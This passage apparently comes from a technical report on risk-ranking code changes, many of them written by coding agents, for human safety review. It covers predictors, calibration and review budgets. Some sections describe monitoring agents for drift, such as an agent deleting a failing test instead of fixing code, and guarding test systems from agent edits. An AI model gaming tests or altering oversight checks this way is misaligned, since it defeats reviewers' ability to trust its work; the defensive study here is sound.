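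DRS-OSS reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier model in the comparison. Flagging the riskiest 10% of changes caught 50.3% of those that introduced bugs, and flagging 30% caught 86.4%. These recall figures need some caution because the one for the riskiest 5% conflicts with the paper's other results. The paper's precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 19% of the test changes introduced bugs. The riskiest 5% could therefore contain at most 26% of them (5 ÷ 19), but the paper reports 31.5%. The two sets of results may come from different samples.

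Kurup and colleagues worked on Amazon Prime Video, where a faulty change during a live match can affect millions of viewers. They used 28 features of the change and the files it edits, such as how deeply the code nests its conditions and how often it breaks style rules, but no data about developers or project history. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, extracted most of the measurements. XGBoost then combined them using many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and added up the trees' outputs. This kind of model can learn, for example, that a long edit adds risk mainly in a complicated file.

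XGBoost identified incident-causing changes with a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six examples, had similar recall but a precision of only 15.7%. Stronger language models have appeared since, so that gap may have narrowed.

A precision of 92.6% at a base rate of 5% is probably higher than the model would achieve in daily use. Kurup and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model could therefore learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on, and closely related changes could appear in both the training and test sets. The risky changes also came from the 40 packages with the most incidents. If the safe ones came from a wider range of code, the model may partly have learned to identify those packages rather than risky changes.

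Kurup and colleagues found that leaving out the size of the edit made almost no difference to their results, and they conclude that complexity matters more than size. This differs from the earlier finding that size was among the strongest predictors. One possible reason is that they averaged measurements across the files in a change, which partly hides the total size of an edit spread over many files.

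At ING, Kapel and colleagues compared the bank's rules for estimating the risk of a change with three tree-based models, using 175,000 change tickets that covered hardware and networks as well as software. XGBoost had the highest AUC, 0.71, but they preferred LightGBM, which had an AUC of 0.67. The wording of the description, the system affected and the team responsible had the most influence on LightGBM's predictions. Precision was between 2% and 5%. Since 2.4% of all changes caused high-priority incidents, some of the models did little better than picking changes at random.

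Kapel and colleagues preferred LightGBM because it had the highest "weighted recall", 0.91. But their formula makes weighted recall the same as overall accuracy. A model that flagged nothing would score about 0.98, or roughly 0.9 with the extra weight they give to severe incidents. The AUC is therefore better evidence that the models improved on the rules.

The four tests used very different data:

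| Study | Harm predicted | Changes tested | Share harmful | Tested only on later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and colleagues | Severe incidents at Meta | About 181,000 | 0.17% | Yes |
| Sayedsalehi and colleagues | Bugs in Apache projects | Latest tenth of the data | About 19% (implied) | Yes |
| Kurup and colleagues | Incidents at Prime Video | 2,980 | 5% | No |
| Kapel and colleagues | High-priority incidents at ING | About 30,000 | 2.4% (whole year) | Yes |

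### Signals from coding agents

None of those four studies separates AI-written changes from human-written ones. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) covers only agent-written changes. Its tree-based model predicted which of 33,707 pull requests would be in the top 20% for reviews and comments, using information available at submission, such as size, file types and whether the description included a plan.

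The model reached an AUC of 0.957 on later pull requests and about 0.83 on repositories absent from its training data. Size alone gave 0.933 in the first test but 0.65 in the second, so the other features seem to matter most in unfamiliar code. Reviewers who read the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would see 69% of the high-effort ones.

Review effort is a poor proxy for harm, because a long, tidy reorganisation can attract dozens of comments while a reversed lock condition may attract none. Rejection is also a poor proxy. Siddiq and colleagues found that rejection of security-related agent changes was more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics. A ranker trained on effort or rejection may mostly learn to identify changes that are tedious to review.

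An agent's track record on one kind of task is closer to what a safety reviewer needs. Meta's RACER agent works from runbooks, prepared prompts for one type of change. Adams and colleagues explain that before a runbook's changes can land automatically, it must have a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and rejections, and a minimum number of landed changes. The minimum matters because incidents are rare. At the 0.17% incident rate in Meta's 2024 test, a runbook of average risk has about a 43% chance of landing 500 changes without an incident.

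### Comparing the code with the developer's intent

Developers usually tell an agent what they want in writing, so a program can check whether the code matches the request. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that makes this check and also picks out the parts of a change that most need attention.

ARCTIC first infers the developer's intent, or reason for the change, from the conversation with the agent, the change's description, and any plan or linked documents. It doesn't use the code, because it might then infer what the agent did instead of what the developer wanted. The researchers tested this on 121 AI-written changes whose true intents one researcher had written down. Another language model judged whether the inferred intents matched the true ones, and precision and recall were both about 0.88.

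The system then checks for drift, a mismatch between that intent and the code. A language model summarises the code without access to the description or conversation, and another compares the summary with the intent. The drift score runs from 0 to 100 and is divided into five grades, from perfect alignment to major drift. It rises when the agent fails to follow instructions or makes harmful changes nobody requested.

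On 118 changes, the system's drift grades agreed well with those of human annotators, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.907. This measure penalises an error by the square of its distance, so being four grades out counts 16 times as much as being one grade out. The system chose exactly the right grade for 64.4% of the changes and was weakest on the middle grades. The researchers deliberately included many examples of every grade, so agreement could be lower in a real queue, where major drift is presumably rarer.

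Drift from what the developer wanted overlaps only partly with danger. If a developer asks an agent to switch off a noisy alarm and the agent does so, the change is dangerous but shows no drift. Checking for drift is better suited to catching an agent that deletes a failing test when the developer wanted it to fix the code.

Maddila and colleagues tested a system that ranks regions within a change. One language-model pass proposes regions that need attention, another discards weak suggestions, and the system orders the rest by severity. The test covered 298 changes, 208 of which contained at least one problem that a human reviewer had identified. On those 208, the system found 9.7% of the known problems (its recall), with a precision of 10.8%. Both figures were about three times as high as for Meta's existing AI reviewer, but a person who read only the highlighted regions would still miss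 most of the known problems.

Some of the system's apparent false alarms may be real faults that no reviewer mentioned. Testing it against incidents traced to exact lines would be more reliable. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) does this at a large technology company, using outages that engineers attributed to particular landed changes.

The region ranker is less convincing as a way to choose which changes people read. It commented on 58.2% of the problematic changes, compared with 23.9% for the existing reviewer. But its results on all 298 changes imply that it also commented on about 38% of the clean ones, compared with about 5% for the existing reviewer. If each tool flagged hazards at the same rate as the problems in this test, the region ranker would flag 12 of the 20 weekly hazards along with about 370 harmless changes. The existing reviewer would flag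 5 hazards and about 48 harmless changes, which would fit within the review budget.

Maddila and colleagues also sorted review comments by topic. Only 2.0% of 2,000 AI comments concerned security, compared with 19.1% of human comments. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI reviewer, because the human sample contained only comments that had led to a code change, while the AI sample contained every kind. Among useful AI comments that code authors had acted on, 20.1% concerned security. The 2.0% figure still matters for a ranker, because a risk score based on the number of AI comments would mostly reflect style and design.

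### Checking whether scores are calibrated

A ranker can order changes well and still give the wrong probabilities. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the changes with a predicted risk of 5% turn out to be hazardous. Calibration matters when people use a score for gating or multiply it by severity.

The ING results show how badly calibrated a score can be. Kapel and colleagues present their scores as probabilities from 0 to 100. The best cut-off for XGBoost was 98, but only about 5% of the changes above it caused incidents.

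The usual test of calibration sorts changes into bands by score and compares the average prediction in each band with how often the hazard occurred. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) describes bands of equal width and bands with equal numbers of changes. Bands with equal numbers suit rare hazards better, because nearly all the scores should be low and would fall into one or two bands of equal width.

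Suppose a team fully labels ten weeks of the running example, which gives 10,000 changes and 200 hazards, and divides them into ten bands of 1,000:

| Band, riskiest first | Average predicted risk | Hazards predicted | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 22 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.0% | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.5% | 5 | 1 |
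| 8 | 0.3% | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The order is good, with 60% of the hazards in the top band, but the predictions are about twice as high as they should be. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of changes in the band × |predicted rate − observed rate|)

The calibration error here is 2 percentage points, which is as large as the base rate. A ranker that gave every change a risk of exactly 2% would have a calibration error of zero, but it would be useless for ranking changes. For rare hazards, the table is therefore more informative than this single number.

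Shahini and colleagues measured this error for three published bug predictors on two open-source projects, where 8% and 13% of changes introduced bugs. The average error was 3% and 9% for a logistic regression based on lines added, but 33% and 35% for DeepJIT, a neural network. They also tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores to probabilities, using labelled changes kept apart from the training data. It helped the worst-calibrated models most and made little difference to the regression. It normally leaves the order of changes the same because the curve rises steadily.

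Some miscalibration comes from how engineers prepare the training data. Only 0.23% of the changes in Meta's training data had caused severe incidents, so Abreu and colleagues resampled them to get five harmless changes for every harmful one. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would give inflated scores, but a simple formula corrects them:

real odds = score odds × (0.0023 ÷ 0.9977) ÷ (1 ÷ 5) ≈ score odds × 0.0115

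A raw score of 50%, or odds of 1, then corresponds to a real risk of about 1.1%. Meta's RADAR avoids this problem by using percentiles, which show only how a change ranks against others. Sayedsalehi and colleagues call their scores calibrated, but they also changed the mix of training data and report no calibration test.

### When the generator changes

None of these studies trained a risk model on human-written changes and then tested it on AI-written ones. Kurup and colleagues argue that their features would still work because they describe the code, not its author, but they didn't test this. Abreu and colleagues tested iDiffLlama on a second organisation within Meta, where flagging 10% of changes caught 39.4% of incidents, nearly the same share as in the first. This is encouraging for transfer between codebases, but the data are from 2023 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all the code.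 Dao and colleagues left each agent out of training in turn and reported AUCs above 0.95 on the omitted agent, but their model predicts effort rather than risk.

Author experience is the feature most likely to mislead. RACER lands about 12,000 changes every four weeks. A person landing 44 changes a month, the recent average at the company that He and colleagues studied, would need more than 20 years to land as many. A regression that associates author experience with lower risk would rate the agent's changes as much safer because of volume alone. Using the experience of the developer who wrote the prompt doesn't solve the problem, since that person may never have read the code. Replacing the feature with the version of the generator and its record on the same kind of task probably makes more sense.

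Other features can lose their meaning less obviously. A careful test plan may once have been a sign of a careful author, but an agent can write one for every change. Test plans are then more weakly linked to harm, and the ranker needs new labels to learn this. If agents only write longer changes, and long changes are as risky as before, the ranking may still be right and recalibration may be enough.

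A ranker can be well calibrated on average and still underestimate the risk of changes from one generator. Suppose two generators each write half of the thousand weekly changes, and the ranker predicts 10 hazards from each. If one produces 5 and the other 15, the total of 20 matches the prediction, but the ranker has underestimated the second generator's hazards by a third.

A team that replaces its generator should therefore repeat several checks:

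1. Give the old and new generators the same few hundred tasks and compare their scores. If far more or fewer changes pass the old cut-off, find out whether the risk has changed or only the style. Recalculate percentiles too, because they compare each change with the old generator's work.
2. Restart the track records. A runbook's clean 60 days are weak evidence once a different model carries out its instructions.
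3. Have experts grade a random sample of the new generator's changes, since labels from incidents take months to arrive. At a base rate of 2%, 300 changes contain only about 6 hazards, enough to reveal a sharp rise in danger but not a modest one.
4. Measure recall and calibration separately for the new generator and, where there are enough cases, for each kind of harm.
5. Check whether the new generator and the ranker come from the same model family, in case the ranker is lenient towards its own kind of code.

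Dao and colleagues recommend periodic retraining as agents improve, and Kapel and colleagues retrained their model daily in one test. Frequent retraining helps only if the labels for recent changes are also up to date. Otherwise, the ranker learns to rate the new generator's changes as low risk because nobody has found their hazards yet.

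## Turning risk estimates into a review order

Many reviewers already rank changes informally. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of developers said they assess a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it. One engineer prioritized a colleague's changes because the colleague works on critical areas. Prioritizing by author is less useful when one agent writes code for every area. Risk scores can replace it, but sorting changes from the highest probability of harm to the lowest is right only under fairly narrow conditions.

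### The probability ranking principle

The theory behind this kind of sorting is the probability ranking principle from information retrieval, the study of how search systems find documents. Under this principle, a system should list documents in decreasing order of their probability of being relevant to the user. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval*, this order gives the best results the available data allow, as long as the system estimates the probabilities as accurately as it can. For code review, we can rank changes by their probability of being hazardous instead.

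The principle holds because the expected number of hazardous changes among any 100 that reviewers read is the sum of their probabilities of being hazardous. The 100 changes most likely to be hazardous therefore give the highest total. The same is true for any other number of changes, so nobody needs to know in advance how far down the list reviewers will get.

*The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. In code review, these assumptions require that the probabilities at least put the changes in the right order, that every hazard matters equally, and that every change takes equally long to read. The benefit of reading one change also can't depend on which others people read. Robertson thought this last assumption was the main problem.

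Adding costs to the principle doesn't necessarily change the order. *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), a section of another textbook, assigns a cost C₁ to missing a relevant document and a cost C₀ to retrieving an irrelevant one. The next document to retrieve is the one with the lowest value of:

C₀ × (1 − p) − C₁ × p

Here p is the probability of relevance. The value falls steadily as p rises, so the order is the same as before. The order can change only if the losses differ between items. They do in code review, where one faulty change might delay a report and another might kill a patient.

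### Five changes and an hour to read them

Expected harm (probability times severity) accounts for these differences. Dividing it by reading time gives expected harm per minute. The table shows both for five changes, with severity in arbitrary units.

| Change | Probability of harm | Severity | Minutes to read | Expected harm | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: logging setting | 0.30 | 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
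| B: authentication check | 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |
| C: dosage formula | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| D: interface refactor (reorganised code) | 0.20 | 2 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| E: dependency update (newer outside library) | 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes, works down the list and skips any change that would take longer than the time left. The expected harm covered is the sum of the expected harm from each change the reviewer reads.

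| Order | Changes read | Minutes used | Expected harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | A, E, B | 60 | 7.3 |
| By expected harm | C, B | 60 | 25 |
| By expected harm per minute | C, E, A | 40 | 22.3 |

Ordering by probability does badly because the reviewer never reaches the dosage formula, which accounts for 72% of the expected harm in the five changes. But the hour would feel more productive. If the five risks are independent, the reviewer has a 40% chance of finding at least one harmful change by reviewing A, E and B, but only a 7% chance by reviewing C and B. That lower chance could become a problem, since *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) suggests that developers may stop following predictions if the first few items contain no defects.

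Expected harm also depends on treating severity as a number, so that one harm of 1,000 units is as bad as ten harms of 100. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, considered a similar problem in document search, where documents differ in both degree and probability of relevance. They concluded that neither measure is adequate alone and that no single principle can replace both. Multiplying probability by severity is therefore a choice about how to weigh the two. Teams can test how much that choice matters by varying the numbers. In the example, ordering by expected harm selects B and C as long as the severity of C is above 100, so even a large error in C's estimated severity might not affect what the reviewer reads.

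### Why harm per minute loses here

Expected harm per minute is usually the better rule because it accounts for what else a reviewer could do with the time. Suppose one change has an expected harm of 6 and takes an hour to read, while six others each have an expected harm of 2 and take ten minutes. With one hour available, a reviewer who orders by expected harm reads only the first change and covers 6 units of harm, while one who orders by harm per minute reads the other six and covers 12.

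The rule does worse in the five-change example because the changes don't fit exactly into the available time. After C and E, the reviewer has 30 minutes left and B takes 40, so only A fits and 20 minutes go unused. If reading three-quarters of B covered three-quarters of its expected harm, the rule would cover 25.75 units, more than either of the other orders.

This is the knapsack problem of choosing items with different weights and values to get the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first is optimal if items can be split, but not always if they must stay whole. If the reviewer takes changes in order of expected harm per minute of review until one doesn't fit in the time left, the expected harm covered falls short of the best possible total by less than the expected harm of that one change. This shortfall could be a large share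 of the total for an hour of review, but is usually a small share of the total for a week.

A computer can also find the best selection exactly. For 1,000 changes and a weekly review budget of 2,500 minutes, the standard method fills in a table with one row per change and one column per minute. That takes 2.5 million simple steps, or seconds at most. But the reviewer needs to know the budget in advance and stick to it. If a meeting cuts the hour to 30 minutes, someone who started with B will have covered almost nothing.

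Errors in the estimates are probably a bigger problem than solving the knapsack problem. Bug prediction researchers usually use lines of code as a proxy for inspection time. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025), for example, measures how many buggy lines people would find by inspecting 20% of all lines, and treats decreasing defect density as the ideal order. But ten lines of a dosage formula may take longer to check than 500 lines of renamed variables. Every review also takes a few minutes to set up, so line counts alone underestimate the time needed to review tiny changes.

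Dividing by size also magnifies small errors in probability. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) gives an example in which lowering one predicted probability from 0.02 to 0.01 moves a component behind a very large one, reducing the share of defects found in the first 20% of the code from 100% to 67%. Sorting in two stages can limit such errors. CBS+, a method described in *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022), first separates the changes that look defect-prone from the rest, then ranks them by defect-proneness and size. A safety team could do the same with expected harm, so that one-line edits with almost no risk don't rise to the top just because they are quick to read.

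### Changes that always get a review

A person should review some changes whatever their risk score, because the score may be badly wrong. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a "high-risk lane" for changes to core components, with extra security tests and sign-off from the engineers responsible for the code. It warns that a dangerous change could bypass this scrutiny if a risk model misclassifies it as low-risk. A rule based on what a change touches avoids that danger because it doesn't use the model's score.

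Meta has several such rules. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR excludes open-source code and code that needs additional reviews under other policies. It also permanently blocks RACER runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Runbooks with words such as "test" in their names can't land changes automatically either, so that agents don't alter the testing system without human oversight. Filtering by name is crude, but it protects safeguards when a model trained on incidents might underestimate the risk of changing them.

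Mandatory reviews take time from the ranked list. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 weekly changes require review and all of them rank outside the top 100. Reviewers then have time for only the first 70 changes on the ranked list. If places 71 to 100 contain 2 hazardous changes and the 30 mandatory ones contain 1, reviewers find 11 hazardous changes instead of 12. This is worthwhile if the one found through mandatory review is a fatal dosage error, but not if it would only cause a short outage. Mandatory classes therefore have to be much narrower than "all payment code" or "all deployment settings".

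### Ranking by the mean or by an upper bound

Two changes can have the same estimated risk even though the estimate for one is much less certain. Uncertainty can also affect the review order when the estimates differ. Suppose the estimated risk of B, the authentication check, is between 4% and 6%, with a mean of 5%. Another change, F, has the same severity and reading time but uses a configuration format that the agent has never edited before. Its estimated risk is 1% but could be as high as 8%. B comes first if changes are ranked by mean expected harm (5 units to F's 1), but F comes first if they are ranked by the upper bound (8 units to B's 6).

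If the mean risk estimates are accurate, ranking changes by the mean covers more harm today than putting uncertain changes first. A change that is equally likely to have a risk of 0% or 4% has the same expected harm as an equally severe change with a known risk of 2%, so uncertainty alone is no reason to read it first. For severity, too, the average over all outcomes matters more than the most likely outcome. A fault with a 99% chance of causing 1 unit of harm and a 1% chance of causing 1,000 has an average severity of about 11.

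The best argument for the upper bound is that a review can also improve later estimates. The team learns much more from reading F if the agent is about to submit 30 similar changes than if F is a one-off. A second argument is that the means may be too low for unfamiliar code, because nobody has found its hazards yet.

Ranking by the upper bound will still place a risky change low in the queue if the ranker gives it a low risk estimate with little uncertainty. After a team switches to a new code generator, nearly every change may be unfamiliar, and this ranking could fill the queue with changes that are new but not especially risky. It probably makes sense to rank by the mean and reserve a few review slots each week for uncertain kinds of change that are likely to recur.

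### Near-identical changes from one prompt

*Probabilistic Retrieval* quotes an objection from the researcher Goffman that one document can raise or lower the value of the others. An agent can easily create this situation because one prompt can produce the same edit in dozens of places.

Suppose one prompt produces 40 near-identical changes, with a 10% chance that a mistake in the prompt makes all of them hazardous. If the prompt has no such mistake, each change still has a 1% chance of being hazardous because of the code around it. Each change therefore has a risk of about 11% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01), which might put all 40 near the top of the queue. Reading them all would use 40% of the weekly budget and find more than 4 hazardous changes on average. But there is a 90% chance that the prompt is sound, in which case reviewers would find fewer than one hazardous change on average.

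After the first review, the other 39 estimates should change. If the first change is safe, the prompt was sound, and the risk of each of the others falls to 1%. If the first change is hazardous, their risk rises to about 92%, and the reviewer can send the whole batch back to the agent without reading the rest. Reviewing the first change is therefore more useful than its own score indicates, and reviewing the others is much less useful until someone has read the first.

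Chen and Karger (2006) point out in *Less is More* that if a search system's model of relevance is wrong, ranking by probability repeats the mistake all the way down the list. Their method chooses each document as if every document above it had turned out to be irrelevant, which pushes down near-copies and makes the list more varied. In tests on standard search collections, it returned at least one relevant document more often than ranking by probability did. Safety reviewers want to find all the hazards, not just one, so they should replace the assumption that earlier items were irrelevant with the actual review results as soon as they have them.

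How many changes one review can cover depends on how the changes were made. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes a fully specified edit across many files, and engineers at Meta can approve it once for all its changes. Adams and colleagues explain that when a language model writes the edits, each change must pass its own checks because the output can vary. For a batch written by an agent, a reviewer might read one typical change and the one that differs most from it before deciding about the rest.

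### Changes that are hazardous together

Goffman's objection also works in the other direction, because two harmless changes can be dangerous together. Suppose one change removes a login check from an internal tool, which is safe because only people on the company's network can reach it. Another change makes several internal tools available on the internet, which is safe as long as they all require a login. Each change deserves a low score on its own, but if both land, anyone can use the tool. Shihab and colleagues found that developers were more likely to misjudge changes that had other changes linked to them.

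A thousand changes form 499,500 pairs, which are far too many for people to check and would take a lot of compute even for a language model. A more practical approach is to group only changes that share something, such as a file, a permission, a service or the task that led to them. The ranker can then score each group as a single change and send a risky group to one reviewer.

Risk scores can also go out of date. The ranker may have scored both changes in the morning, before either had landed. If the first lands at noon, the second becomes hazardous but keeps its old score. Rescoring waiting changes whenever a related one lands would catch this, unless the two land at almost the same moment.

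### Changes that never reach the top

A low-risk change can wait forever if riskier ones keep arriving. If it needs a review before merging, it stays unmerged while the surrounding code changes, and it may no longer fit when someone reads it.

Computer schedulers often handle this problem by raising the priority of old tasks, a technique called ageing. In the five-change example, A has an expected harm per minute of 0.03 and B has 0.125. If each day of waiting adds 0.02, A will rank above a newly submitted change like B after five days.

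Ageing works only if reviewers can clear the queue. With 1,000 changes arriving each week and time to read 100, the backlog grows by 900 a week, and old changes soon fill the top of the list. Reviewers would then read changes roughly in order of arrival and find about 10% of the hazards, no better than picking at random. The other 900 have to be handled another way, such as by automated checks, a quick look or rejection, and the choice among these depends on how much review each change gets. Waiting doesn't in itself make a change more dangerous. If the surrounding code is different by the time a change is reviewed, the ranker should rescore the change instead of adding points for its age.

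Delaying a review has a different effect when the change has already landed, as Meta allows for some human-written changes, because any hazard can do damage until someone finds it. Suppose B and C are both live and each does expected harm at a steady rate proportional to its figure in the table. Reading B first leaves C live for an extra 40 minutes, while reading C first leaves B live for an extra 20. C also does harm four times as fast, so reading B first causes eight times as much extra harm. If reviewers are going to read everything, ordering by expected harm per minute of review always minimises this kind of damage, because no review time is left unused.

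### Updating the order as reviewers work

Chen and Karger describe Bookstein's earlier proposal for a search system that uses feedback on whether the previous documents were relevant to choose the next one. In a related machine-learning approach called active learning, the model chooses which examples people should label next, then learns from their answers.

Yu, Theisen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning*, tested this idea on security inspection. They used 28,750 source files from the Firefox web browser, 271 of which contained known vulnerabilities. Their tool, HARMLESS, started with no labels and worked as follows:

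1. Describe each file by how often it uses each of 4,000 words and symbols.
2. Choose files at random for inspection, 100 at a time, until one proves vulnerable.
3. Train a simple classifier on the files inspected so far, along with some uninspected files that it assumes are safe.
4. Until inspectors have found ten vulnerable files, choose the files the classifier is least sure about. After that, choose the ones it considers most likely to be vulnerable.
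5. Add the new results and train the classifier again.

The researchers simulated each inspection by looking up the answer in Firefox's vulnerability records, and they ran each version 30 times. They also tried adding crash reports, using software metrics such as complexity and length instead of the text, and inspecting files in a fixed order from most crashes to fewest. The table shows the median share of files that inspectors would have to read to find a given share of the vulnerable ones.

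| Method | 60% found | 80% found | 90% found | 95% found | 99% found | 100% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning from text | 5% | 9% | 14% | 20% | 34% | 85% |
| Active learning from text and crashes | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 36% | 59% |
| Active learning from software metrics | 49% | 60% | 66% | 72% | 94% | 99% |
| Fixed order by crashes | 5% | 11% | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
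| Random order | 59% | 79% | 89% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

The fixed order did as well as active learning at first, then failed because some vulnerable files had never crashed. Active learning from text could keep finding vulnerable files, but inspectors would have had to read roughly 14,700 more files to find the last 3 or so and go from 99% to 100%. Even to reach 95%, they would have read about 22 files for each vulnerable one.

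Those figures hold only if inspectors never miss a vulnerability. When Yu and colleagues simulated inspectors who missed half of them, recall fell from 96% to 48%. HARMLESS can reduce this loss by selecting files for a second person to check, choosing those that were marked safe but that the classifier rates most likely to be vulnerable. Rechecking half the files raised recall to 71%, with total readings equal to 39% of the number of files. Having two people check every file that the first had called safe gave almost the same recall, 72%, but raised total readings to 54%. In a code review queue, quick approval of a change with a high risk score could likewise be a reason for a second reading.

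The Firefox results may not apply directly to a queue of changes. In the simulation, every file took the same effort to read, and vulnerabilities missing from the records didn't count as finds. The set of files was also fixed, so inspectors could keep reading until they had found nearly everything. A team that reads only 10% of each week's changes can't do that, so it would still need an audit sample to find kinds of hazard that the model doesn't yet detect.

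An updating queue could still learn quickly. In the running example, reviewers find 12 hazardous changes a week, so a tool like HARMLESS would have its first ten hazardous examples within days. Yu and colleagues suggest retraining about every 10 inspections in practice instead of every 100, because computing time usually costs much less than inspection time.

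## Deciding how much human review each change gets

A review order determines which change a person reads first. It doesn't determine how far down the list people should read, or whether a change near the top needs one reader or two. Both decisions depend on reviewers' limited time, since an hour spent on one change can't be spent on another.

### The break-even probability

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs:

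probability of harm × severity × chance that the reviewer catches the fault > cost of review

Rearranging this gives the lowest risk at which a review pays for itself:

break-even probability = cost of review ÷ (severity × catch rate)

Suppose a review costs $100, a hazardous change does $50,000 of harm if it lands, and reviewers catch half of the hazardous changes they review. A review breaks even when the probability that the change is hazardous is 100 ÷ (50,000 × 0.5), or 0.4%. Reviewing a change with a 1% risk prevents $250 of harm on average, which is worth the $100 cost, but reviewing one with a 0.1% risk prevents only $25.

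Doctors face the same decision when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that Pauker and Kassirer worked out in the 1970s. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (r + 1), where r is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. In code review, a needless review wastes $100. Skipping the review of a hazardous change costs $24,900 on average, which is the $25,000 of harm that a review would have prevented minus the $100 saved. So r is 249, and the threshold is again 0.4%.

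Nixon and colleagues also restate the rule for cases where nobody can put a price on the harm. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile only if failing to treat the disease is at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as treating needlessly. At 20%, that ratio is 4. For a code change with a 2% risk, it is 49. A team may find it easier to agree that leaking patient records is more than 49 times as bad as wasting a review than to agree on a price for the leak.

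The catch rate should count only faults that would otherwise get through. If automated tests would have stopped half of the faults that reviewers catch, the useful catch rate in the example is 25%, and the break-even probability doubles to 0.8%. Similarly, the severity figure should count only the extra loss from finding a bug late, such as lost revenue and emergency patches. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (Herbold, 2019) leaves out the cost of repairing a bug, because someone has to repair it whether they find it before or after release. It does include the cost of setting up and running the prediction system, which a team would have to recover from the losses the system prevents.

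Under the formula, nearly every change is worth reviewing for the worst harms. At a severity of $5 million, the break-even probability is 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and no published risk model can reliably distinguish a change with that risk from one with ten times as much. This is another reason to require review for a few narrow classes of change instead of relying on a score.

### A quick look, a full review or two readers

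The same calculation applies to each extra step of review, which has to pay for itself. In this invented example, severity is still $50,000:

| Level of review | Cost | Chance of catching a hazard | Risk above which the extra step pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | $20 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Full review | $100 | 50% | 0.53% |
| Full review by two people | $200 | 75% | 0.8% |

Going from a quick look to a full review costs another $80 and raises the catch rate by 30 percentage points, so it is worth the cost when a change's risk is above 80 ÷ (50,000 × 0.3), or 0.53%. The 75% catch rate for two reviewers assumes that the second catches half of what the first missed. That is probably optimistic, since a fault that one engineer overlooks is often hard for others to see too. If the second reviewer raised the catch rate by only 5 points, a change would need a risk of at least 4% to justify adding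 them.

### When most changes are worth reviewing

The break-even probability doesn't depend on how many reviewers a company has. In the ten-week calibration example, hazards made up 12% of the riskiest tenth of changes, 3% of the next tenth and 0.8% of the sixth. The six riskiest tenths are all above the break-even probability of 0.4%, so 600 of the 1,000 weekly changes are worth reviewing, but reviewers have time for only 100.

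| Places in the weekly list | Hazards | Cost of reviewing them all | Harm prevented at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 12 | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| 101–200 | 3 | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| 201–600 | 4.8 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| 601–1,000 | 0.2 | $40,000 | $5,000 |

When the company stops at 100 changes, it uses a different cut-off from the formula's. If the hundredth change has a risk of 5%, the company is acting as though a review cost $1,250 or the harm were only $4,000, and its managers may not believe either.

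One solution is to pay for more reviewers. Another 500 reviews a week would cost $50,000 and prevent $195,000 of harm, if the company could find enough people who understand the code. Asking the existing reviewers to read faster lowers the catch rate. If they read 200 changes in the time they used to spend on 100, and their catch rate halves to 25%, they catch fewer than 4 hazards a week instead of 6.

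Something like this may have happened at Salesforce. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that code volume there rose by about 30% and that changes regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. The time people spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off or fell, and they concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes.

With so little time, a second reading of one change may be more useful than a first reading of another. If the two readers' mistakes are independent, a second reading of an average change in the top 100 has a 3% chance of catching a hazard that the first reader missed (0.12 × 0.25), while a first reading of an average change in the next hundred has a 1.5% chance of catching one (0.03 × 0.5). But if the second reader catches only a tenth of what the first one missed, the 3% falls to 0.6%, and it is better to read a new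 change.

A company can also make changes safer by putting each new feature behind a switch that lets engineers turn it off within minutes. The harm from a typical fault might then fall from $50,000 to $5,000. The break-even probability would rise to 4%, and only about the top 100 changes would exceed it, which is as many as reviewers can read. The switch helps with faults that disrupt a service, but turning off a feature can't undo an injury or recover stolen data.

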